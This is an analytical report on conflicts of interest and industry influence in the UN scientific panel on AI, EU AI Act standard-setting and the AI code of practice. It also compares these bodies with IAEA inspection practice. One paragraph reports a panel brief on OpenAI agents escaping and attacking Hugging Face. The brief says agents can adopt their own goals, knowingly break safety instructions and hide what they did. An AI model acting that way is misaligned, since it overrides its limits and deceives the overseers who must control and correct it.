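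An open call in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) reviewed the candidates, and Guterres proposed 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed them all on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

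The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. It also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, as the Inquirer reported. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records more specific concerns from two other governments. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's links to Russian institutions, including a senior post at a state-owned bank.

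An early United Nations (2025) draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but it covered "all actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The United Nations (2025) draft of 24 June made disclosure compulsory and dropped those three adjectives. The final resolution also requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, both with their nomination and throughout their term.

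The resolution doesn't say who should review these declarations, when a member should step aside or whether the public may see them. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. He adds that they did not establish a process for writing the rest of the rules.

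Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and, where necessary, agreed on measures that included recusal from particular matters. He considers this an example of good practice, but outsiders cannot tell which members have agreed to stay out of which subjects.

Members have also promised, as UN "experts on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise would stop an employer from dictating a paragraph, but a member who owns shares in an AI company has a financial interest in its reputation even if nobody gives an instruction.

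### Who pays for the panel and who staffs it

The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget. It asked Guterres to provide a secretariat "within existing resources" and invited donations from states, companies and foundations, on condition that the UN make them public. When Guterres presented the 40 names, a journalist reminded him that the UN expected to run out of money in July. He replied that there would be many ways to fund work of such global interest (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

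The panel received contributions from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The July report thanks these four donors and says the panel could not have done its work without their contributions. None is a frontier AI company. The report doesn't give the amounts, separate money from in-kind help or mention any conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel depends on any single donor.

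ODET coordinates the secretariat under Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give ODET this role because UN bodies compete for mandates and donations. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the UN does not review the panel's findings. As a precaution, three people from the United Nations University who helped draft and edit the report answered to the panel on its content and to the university only on administrative matters.

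### Members with ties to companies

Guterres described the nominees as "independent of any government, company, or institution" when he announced them. The biographies on the panel's *Panel Members* page show that many have ties to companies.

| Tie | Members |
|---|---|
| Current post at a large company | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce), Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank) |
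| Founder or head of a smaller company | Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut) |
| Past role at a large company | Jian Wang (founder of Alibaba Cloud) |

No biography lists a job at OpenAI or Anthropic. The biographies also don't list shareholdings, and some of the founders may have given up their shares.

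Five of the panel's 40 members work for large companies. Their influence depends on how the panel agrees on its wording. The other members can easily outvote them if a majority decides, but if nearly everyone must agree, a single member could hold out until a sentence about their employer is softened. The July report describes itself as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It doesn't explain how much disagreement that allows, although this was among the procedures Britain had asked the panel to publish.

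### Whose evidence the panel uses

The July report warns that developers control much of the evidence about their own models. They largely design the tests, and government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without independent assessment like that used for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had relied on the same kind of evidence. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) says the panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". The researchers cited benchmark scores and an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. They objected that the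 panel had identified a structural weakness in this evidence, then used the evidence without explaining how it had corrected for the weakness.

The criticism is fair, but it groups together evidence of very different quality. When a company makes a claim about a model that nobody else can use, readers have to take its word. When an outside group such as METR tests a model that a company has lent it, the test depends on the company for access but not for the result. If the model is on public sale, any competent group can repeat the test. The panel's chart of benchmark scores belongs mostly in the better categories. For example, it shows that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The data come from Epoch AI, a research group rather than a developer, but the chart plots the best published scores, some of which developers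 may have published themselves.

According to *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, the UN report's box on dangerous hacking abilities supports its claims about Anthropic's Mythos with three references. Two are Anthropic's own pages, and the third is a blog post by Mozilla, which had access to the model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The blogger also complains that the box leaves out work by AISLE, which had reproduced some of Anthropic's showcase discoveries with eight open-weight models. The blogger was annoyed that the panel had overlooked the blog's own research too, which may have influenced the criticism, but anyone can check the references.

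If the blogger is right about the references, the panel could have used a better source, AISI's test of Mythos Preview, which came out nearly three months before the report. The test would have given the panel independent support for its claims and an outsider's caveats.

Haste may explain some of this. The panel's members first met in March and finished the report in about three months, with one plenary meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) spends six or seven years on each assessment. A panel that has three months and can't run its own tests will use whatever evidence already exists, and companies publish much of it. The panel could still label each claim by its origin, which would take little time. It could also translate the references. It published its summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English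 and French, so many officials can read the claims but can't check their sources.

Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and much less to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They did not doubt anyone's integrity, but without a published method for choosing topics, readers can't tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because of who sits on the panel. It is unclear whether the emphasis helps industry, because it can draw attention away from harms that companies' products already cause but also strengthens the case for strict rules on the largest developers.

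The researchers wrote that the absence of members' declarations and of details about donations is "not evidence of capture", but is the reason more disclosure is needed. They and their publisher also disclosed their own connections to the subject. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

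The panel's later work counts against the idea that companies control it. On 21 September it published a brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies the failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Its criticism of training methods was not limited to OpenAI. Google and Meta train agents too, so panel members from those companies were not just criticizing a competitor.

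### The Byline Times report

Four days after the brief came out, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation of the panel, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed, and the headline named OpenAI and Anthropic. The "conflicts" that the UN acknowledged, according to the headline, could be interests that members had declared and the UN had already dealt with, or interests that the UN had missed.

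A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a direct tie to the company, such as an employee's salary, and how much weaker depends on the funder. Suppose a foundation pays for a professor's laboratory and also owns shares in Anthropic. The foundation gains if Anthropic does well, but the professor gains only if the foundation would reward a favorable report or punish a critical one. If the foundation had instead given a company a grant, with no prospect of profit, it would have no financial reason to want a favorable report. The professor and the foundation might still share an outlook on AI, which is a possible source of bias, though not a financial one.

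The UN itself had published the most direct ties in the members' biographies. Some of these ties are to companies that have invested in other AI developers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Google has in Anthropic. A panel that asked members only about their employers would learn that Barral works for Google DeepMind, but might not consider that she should also avoid working on a passage about Anthropic.

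Public funding can also create ties. Kahl describes the many roles of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio also belongs to the scientific panel that advises the EU on the AI Act. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of AISI's Alignment Project, a £27 million research program funded by government, industry and philanthropic partners. The program later awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded.

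The British government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects receive money, and that the grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. It did not answer the part of the question about what board members had declared or when they had stepped aside. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, but argues that each institution checks its own decision without considering how an expert's roles affect one another. For example, if the UN panel assessed AISI's work, one of the panel's chairs would be judging an institute whose program supports his own organization. That could be a conflict of interest, but not capture by industry.

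The panel doesn't appear to have changed its rules since the Byline Times report. Its members could agree on procedures at any time. The General Assembly could revise the panel's terms in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel.

### Three ways to handle experts' interests

Other scientific bodies have faced the same problem for longer. Tucker and colleagues compare the IPCC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU.

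| Body | What happens to an expert's declaration | What it would mean for a UN panel member who works at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews it in confidence | The committee would know about the member's shares, but readers would not |
| WHO | Disclosure comes before meetings and reports | Colleagues could take the interest into account before they agreed on a text |
| EMA | The full form goes into a searchable public database | Anyone could compare the member's interests with the published report |

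The IPCC's confidentiality may encourage experts to declare more, especially about their families or private finances, but it requires the public to trust the committee. This may be easier to accept at the IPCC because, as Oweke explains, a plenary of all its member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest. However, those governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

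The timing of disclosure matters most for a panel that works fast. If an interest becomes known after publication, readers can discount the passage, but it is too late to assign it to another author. The UN panel's duty of ongoing disclosure could serve the same purpose as the WHO's practice if someone rechecks the declarations before each new brief. Conflicts vary by subject, and the OpenAI brief raised different ones from those a chapter on farming would.

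The EMA's database gives outsiders the most information, and Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel adopt a similar one. But publishing experts' interests doesn't stop a conflicted expert from taking part. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 2024) cites a case that D&A Pharma brought against the European Commission and the EMA. The company won in March 2024 because the expert panel had not been objectively impartial. An AI developer could use the same argument against a decision it disliked, so regulators have a practical reason to be strict about conflicts of interest.

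Tucker and colleagues ask for more than published declarations of interest. They want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on recusal, attention to the balance of each author team, and a clear separation between the scientists and the secretariat. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money goes toward a particular piece of work.

Like the IPCC, the UN panel currently keeps declarations of interest confidential, but it has not announced a standing committee to review them. Publishing a short list of recusals would address much of this problem without disclosing members' finances. Readers could then see what they most need to know, such as that a member from Google took no part in drafting a passage on Google's models.

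### Excluding industry experts

The EU chose a stricter rule for the panel of scientists who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Before the Commission chose the members, the ICCL wrote to it to argue that independence should mean no conflicts of interest at all. The letter quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who holds that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and must be eliminated. Experts with conflicts could sit on the AI Act's separate advisory forum instead.

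If the EU rule applied to the UN panel, it would exclude the five members who work at large companies and probably several founders of smaller ones. It might also exclude Leslie Teo, who leads work on the Southeast Asian language model SEA-LION at AI Singapore, a national program. The loss would fall unevenly, because a country with few AI researchers is more likely to have a leading expert with a commercial role. Ethiopia's only member works for Microsoft, Cabo Verde's runs a company and South Africa's co-founded one. The United States has two members, both professors, and could easily supply others without company ties.

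Exclusion also wouldn't remove industry's influence on the scientists who remained. Oweke points out that companies fund much of AI research and so tilt it toward commercial uses. The ICCL itself complains that AI companies have spent heavily to capture academia. A professor whose doctoral students are funded by a company may be less independent than an engineer who left that company five years ago and sold the shares.

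A panel that reviews published research loses less than it might seem by excluding company employees. An employee of Google DeepMind can't share the company's secrets with 39 colleagues, some of whom work for its rivals. The employee can offer practical judgment, such as whether a test result looks plausible or a proposed safeguard would work. The resolution lets the panel consult outside experts informally, so it could ask for that judgment without giving the employee a say in the final wording.

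The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written before the panel existed, recommended a core committee whose members had no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have a separate advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. In the fuller paper by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), the working groups write regular reports, which the core committee uses to draft the annual report. Experts with industry ties could therefore contribute their knowledge without deciding the content of the annual report. Three of them could still dominate a small working group, so the proposal would need a minimum size for each group or a published record of who wrote what.

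The Oxford arrangement seems better for the UN panel than either the present rules or a complete ban. It would keep employees of large companies involved but take away their say over the final text. The panel could decide case by case on founders of small companies, since a stake in a mapping business in Cabo Verde has little bearing on a judgment about OpenAI.

The same solution wouldn't work for AISI or the AI Office, because their staff have to run the tests. An occasional conversation with a company engineer can't replace someone who works on a model every day. These bodies will have to go on hiring from AI companies, so their safeguards have to apply to the people they hire. They can make recruits sell their shares, keep them off tests of a former employer for a year or two, and set a waiting period before they join a company they have tested. Each of these conditions makes a public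 job less attractive to people who could earn more elsewhere. AISI can partly make up for this with higher pay, but the AI Office's pay scales make that much harder for the EU.

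## Company participation in writing AI standards

AISI and the AI Office can set conditions on the people they hire from AI companies. Europe's standards bodies have less control over the experts who write their standards, because they don't employ them. Companies, universities and campaign groups send these experts and mostly pay for their time. The AI Act sets only general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and critical infrastructure, and leaves the details to harmonized standards. The companies that sell such systems help write those standards.

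### One standard from request to legal effect

EN 18286 is a standard on quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have such procedures.

The process began on 22 May 2023, when the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including quality management. Both are private organizations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The Commission wanted standards that would reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman's 2025 letter opening an inquiry into the process. The EU had never before used harmonized standards to protect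 fundamental rights.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint technical committee they had set up in June 2021. It has five working groups, in which experts speak for themselves or their employers and try to agree on a text. The convenor of the group that handles quality management comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents smaller firms. The editor of the quality management text was Marta Janczarski of Microsoft, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

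When a draft is ready, the national bodies normally open it to public comment and then vote on it formally. Each national body works out its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. EN 18286 may not have gone through all of these steps. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) cites an October 2025 announcement by CEN and CENELEC that they had decided to speed up the AI standards, a decision that the news service MLex described as a pause in the consensus process.

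Seven Commission officials follow the drafting as observers and cannot vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Before approving a finished standard, the Commission checks it against the law and a list of criteria, such as reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission does these checks itself for AI standards, but for earlier standards it used the consulting firm EY, which has its own people in JTC 21.

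If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform to the law, so an authority that thinks otherwise has to show why. According to the Commission's revised request, this presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Following EN 18286 therefore does not show that a company's training data are free of bias. For most high-risk systems, the company checks its own compliance.

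Governments and the European Parliament can still object to a standard after the Commission cites it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### How international texts enter the European process

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, often starts from existing international texts, such as those from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give priority to international standards that meet European legal and market requirements, and under the AI Act drafters must also take such standards into account. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's from IEC.

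*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes how JTC 21 approved a technical specification on unwanted bias in machine learning that it had taken from ISO and IEC. The specification is not a harmonized standard, so a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

Companies have a stronger position in SC 42 than in JTC 21, as far as outsiders can tell. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined SC 42, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups. The observatory found named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 might use, and six of those editors worked for companies. People who had attended both committees told the observatory that large technology companies were almost the only participants in SC 42. No recent published count confirms this, and the latest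 figures the observatory could find for ISO as a whole date from 2004.

International standards are not necessarily worse for the public. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that European experts helped write some of them with EU law in mind. A shared standard also saves companies from proving the same thing differently in each market.

The quality management standard became the main test of how far JTC 21 would rely on SC 42. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, which Janczarski had also edited. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, objected that 42001 covers an organization and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products.

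The two texts also define risk differently. In 42001, risk means risk to the organization, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and tends to reject older ones. Under 42001, the company could treat the bias as a possible cost in lawsuits and lost customers, and weigh it against the profit from the software. Under the AI Act, it has to consider the harm to the applicants, even if none of them finds out or sues.

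JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission also ruled that 42001 could not satisfy Article 17. Companies had tried to bring in a text that suited them, and both the committee and the Commission resisted, but the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

### Who pays for the experts' time

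To take part, an organization usually pays a membership fee to a national standards body, which then sends the organization's experts to the European committee. The experts or their employers normally pay for travel and hotels. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about meetings where people from seven countries supported very similar positions and turned out to have the same line manager. The observatory's sources also suspected that large companies paid consultants to represent them in countries where they had no office.

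In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) reports the same imbalance in who had time to participate, based on interviews with JTC 21 experts for a doctoral thesis. Large companies could afford to send teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money. Someone from a nonprofit told the observatory that just getting access to the documents had taken nine months.

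The EU pays four organizations to represent interests that would otherwise have little voice.

| Organization | Whom it represents | Average EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Smaller firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they have to cover standards on every subject. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, said that collecting comments and attending the meetings was already a full-time job. None of the four organizations can vote on a standard.

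A company can withdraw its experts at any time, and replacing them would take money and training. CEN and CENELEC therefore depend on the companies in Emerson's sense. The companies have good reason to stay, since they would otherwise have to follow rules written by others.

### Counting the seats

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as taking part. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55% of the total. The observatory also counted members of three national mirror committees from published lists. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* gives the resulting industry shares.

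| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| France | not given | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 50% | about 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | not given | not given |

The 55% figure covers industry in general, and more than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and Google together had about 15 current employees on the list, roughly a tenth of its members. The study names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

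The list was also incomplete. It covered 143 experts, but the Commission told the observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and the observatory classified the 143 correctly, industry's share could be anywhere between 39% and 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. Consultants may be keener than civil servants to mention the committee online because they sell their expertise, though the observatory saw no reason to think that any group was more likely than others to do so.

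In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. The results are on a platform that only participants can open.

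Both counts could be right, because consultants are hard to classify. Without the 24 consultants, industry's share of the observatory's list would be only 38%. A self-employed consultant may well tick "independent" on a questionnaire, even if most of their work comes from one large company. JTC 21 doesn't require consultants to declare publicly whom they represent.

CEN and CENELEC gave no figures of their own. The committee's secretariat had not answered the observatory's request for a list of participants. The two bodies later told the Ombudsman's inquiry that, under their rules, working documents should stay within the participating organizations, and that the public is consulted on each finished draft. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

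Even an accurate count of company employees in a working group would be weak evidence of influence. National bodies hold the votes, so ten employees of one company can't affect a ballot unless the company also persuades the national mirror committees. Companies have tried to be present there too. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed at home. Affiliation also doesn't show what a person argued for. For example, an engineer from a European medical device maker may want strict, precise rules that a small competitor would find easier to follow than vague ones.

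Influence over AI standards depends less on attendance than on how much work people do. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. If three of those five worked for technology companies, they could have far more influence than their share of the seats would suggest.

### Looking for influence in the text

Nobody appears to have published an example from EN 18286 of a clause that was included because a company proposed it and that weakened the protection the AI Act was meant to give. Such an example would be the best evidence of harmful company influence. Kris Shrishak of the ICCL, a longtime participant in standards work, described how such a clause could be included. Drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, and a company can submit its existing internal policy. The closer the final standard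 is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, have both been involved in the AI standards work and make a related argument in an analysis of JTC 21. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarizes their view that well-funded companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests, at the expense of people whose rights an AI system might affect. Their concern is what the process allows, and they would want to change it even if companies had so far behaved well.

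Gornet found that standards can also be weak because standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid difficult choices about values. The committee's main text on trustworthy AI was in danger of repeating existing legal and ethical principles without telling developers how to meet them. Vague standards suit companies that want freedom to decide, but engineers who have never had to define fairness might write equally vague ones without any lobbying. The expert who sat on both committees, however, blamed company lobbying for the many ISO/IEC texts that contain recommendations where Europe needs requirements, because requirements cost industry money. Both explanations could be true of different texts.

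Companies may have gained more from delays to the standards than from any wording in them. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but most were still unfinished that November. It then proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of harmonized standards and other support, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the law will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October).

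Some of the observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no documents to prove it. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and EN 18286 took less than three and a half. The delay affected public policy, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture without evidence that the industry intended it.

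### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU had no harmonized standards for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so the AI Office organized a code of practice that developers can choose to sign. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair. More than 1,000 people and organizations took part in the consultation.

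Companies could not vote on the EU AI code or edit it, but developers of general-purpose models had workshops with the experts in charge that other participants could not attend. In a joint investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl called this privileged access and named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the beneficiaries. Civil society groups often had to express their views through emoji reactions on an online platform, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

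The separate workshops had a practical rationale, since the developers would have to carry out the measures and only they knew how their internal tests worked. But the drafters could also have put their questions to the developers in writing and published the answers, which would have let others challenge a claim that some measure was impossible. In the closed workshops, the experts had to judge such claims by themselves.

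Unequal access doesn't show that the developers got the code they wanted. The code recommends much longer outside evaluations than Anthropic allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it does more than describe what companies were already doing. The companies may still have won concessions elsewhere. Outsiders can at least compare the final text with the first draft, which the experts published in November 2024, but they cannot make the same comparison with JTC 21's working documents.

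### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the standards process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the names of consultants' clients and meeting minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

Two court rulings strengthened the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that harmonized standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission had told the observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

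The Commission answered in February 2026 that it fully accepted its duty to monitor the work. But it argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that the 2024 ruling therefore doesn't give the public a right to drafts or minutes. It also admitted that it held no official statistics on whose interests the experts represented. Its officials could open the membership list, but the list showed only which national body had appointed each person, so the Commission could not look up who employed the people writing the standards it has to approve.

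In April Anjinho wrote to the Commission again. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* acknowledges the Commission's cooperation but notes that the court had never decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so. The Ombudsman's press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasized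 that request.

The decision clears the Commission of failing in its own duties but does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and were not the subject of the complaint.

### More money, more openness or a different author

More funding for civil society would help, and existing grants have had some effect. Besides the convenor from Small Business Standards, ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. But funding for work on the European committee doesn't give these groups a vote or guarantee them a place in SC 42, where some of the texts originate. Extra money might do more in the national mirror committees, where a few paid experts could help decide how a country votes. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

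Publishing the experts' employers would be cheaper. The Commission has defended the secrecy by citing personal data and copyright, but the French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees. The observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to requiring them to disclose those conflicts.

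Publishing committee minutes raises a harder problem, because experts may then speak less freely. The Commission also fears that releasing preparatory texts would hurt CEN and CENELEC's income from selling standards. A public log of proposed changes could avoid much of both problems. It would name the employer or client behind each proposal and record whether the committee accepted it, without reporting the discussion. Researchers could then trace a clause to the company behind it, which nobody outside the committee can do today.

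The Commission can also write the rules itself, as "common specifications", under Article 41 of the AI Act. Yeung and Shaw recommend this for standards that affect people's rights or provoke serious political disagreement, and would leave matters such as compatibility between products to the standards bodies. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use the power, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In October it proposed to clarify when it may use common specifications as a back-up, as part of a wider reform of European standard-setting. The proposal would also allow more use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies, which could give companies another way to introduce their own texts.

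The Commission would need more technical staff to write specifications than it needs to review them. A dozen officials could find the weak points in JTC 21's drafts in 2025, but they did not have to write those drafts. Because the AI Office has trouble hiring, the Commission would probably appoint outside experts, as it did for the code of practice. Those experts would again have to ask companies how their systems work. Hennessy and Mügge also warn that heavy Commission intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standardization as a whole.

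Still, the ability to write its own specifications would strengthen the Commission even if it never wrote any. In Emerson's terms, the Commission would have another source for what the standards bodies supply, and companies would gain less from delaying or weakening a draft standard. The threat to write specifications is believable only if the Commission has people who could write them.

Yeung and Shaw's division of labor would be difficult to apply to a standard on bias, because such a standard involves both technical and political questions. Engineers can work out how to measure whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones, but it is a political decision how large a difference the law should tolerate. The Commission could make that decision itself and leave the measurement to JTC 21.

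## How inspectorates and safety regulators in other fields handled dependence

Like the European Commission, inspectorates and regulators in other fields rely on outsiders for technical work that they then have to judge. Nuclear inspectors need laboratories, drug regulators need trial data and money, and aviation regulators need engineers who know the aircraft. They have been managing this dependence for decades, and some of their solutions have failed.

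### Nuclear inspectors and their borrowed laboratories

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors verify it. AISI and CAISI have no comparable right.

For two decades the agency used this right mainly to check declared material at declared sites. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, about twice a year and accounted for the reactor fuel there. Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium at the same site, in buildings the inspectors did not enter. The agency discovered the scale of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave it much wider powers in Iraq.

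The measurements at Tuwaitha had been accurate, but they covered only what Iraq had declared. The agency could already ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed a reason to suspect that site, and it had no satellites or spies of its own.

The agency's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which supplements a country's existing agreement. The country must declare much more, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, but they can give as little as two hours' notice to enter another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take environmental samples. Each country chooses whether to accept the protocol, and by about 2021 it was in force in 136 countries, according to the IAEA. Countries can also stop applying it,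 as Iran did in February 2021.

Environmental sampling works because enriching uranium leaves dust that is very hard to clean up. An inspector wipes surfaces with cotton squares about 10 cm across and sends them to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Technicians there screen the squares for radioactivity and replace the name of the site with a code. They divide the squares among Seibersdorf and a network of outside laboratories, which measure the proportions of different uranium and plutonium isotopes. As *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples* explains, the agency reviews the results and uses them in its evaluation of the country as a whole.

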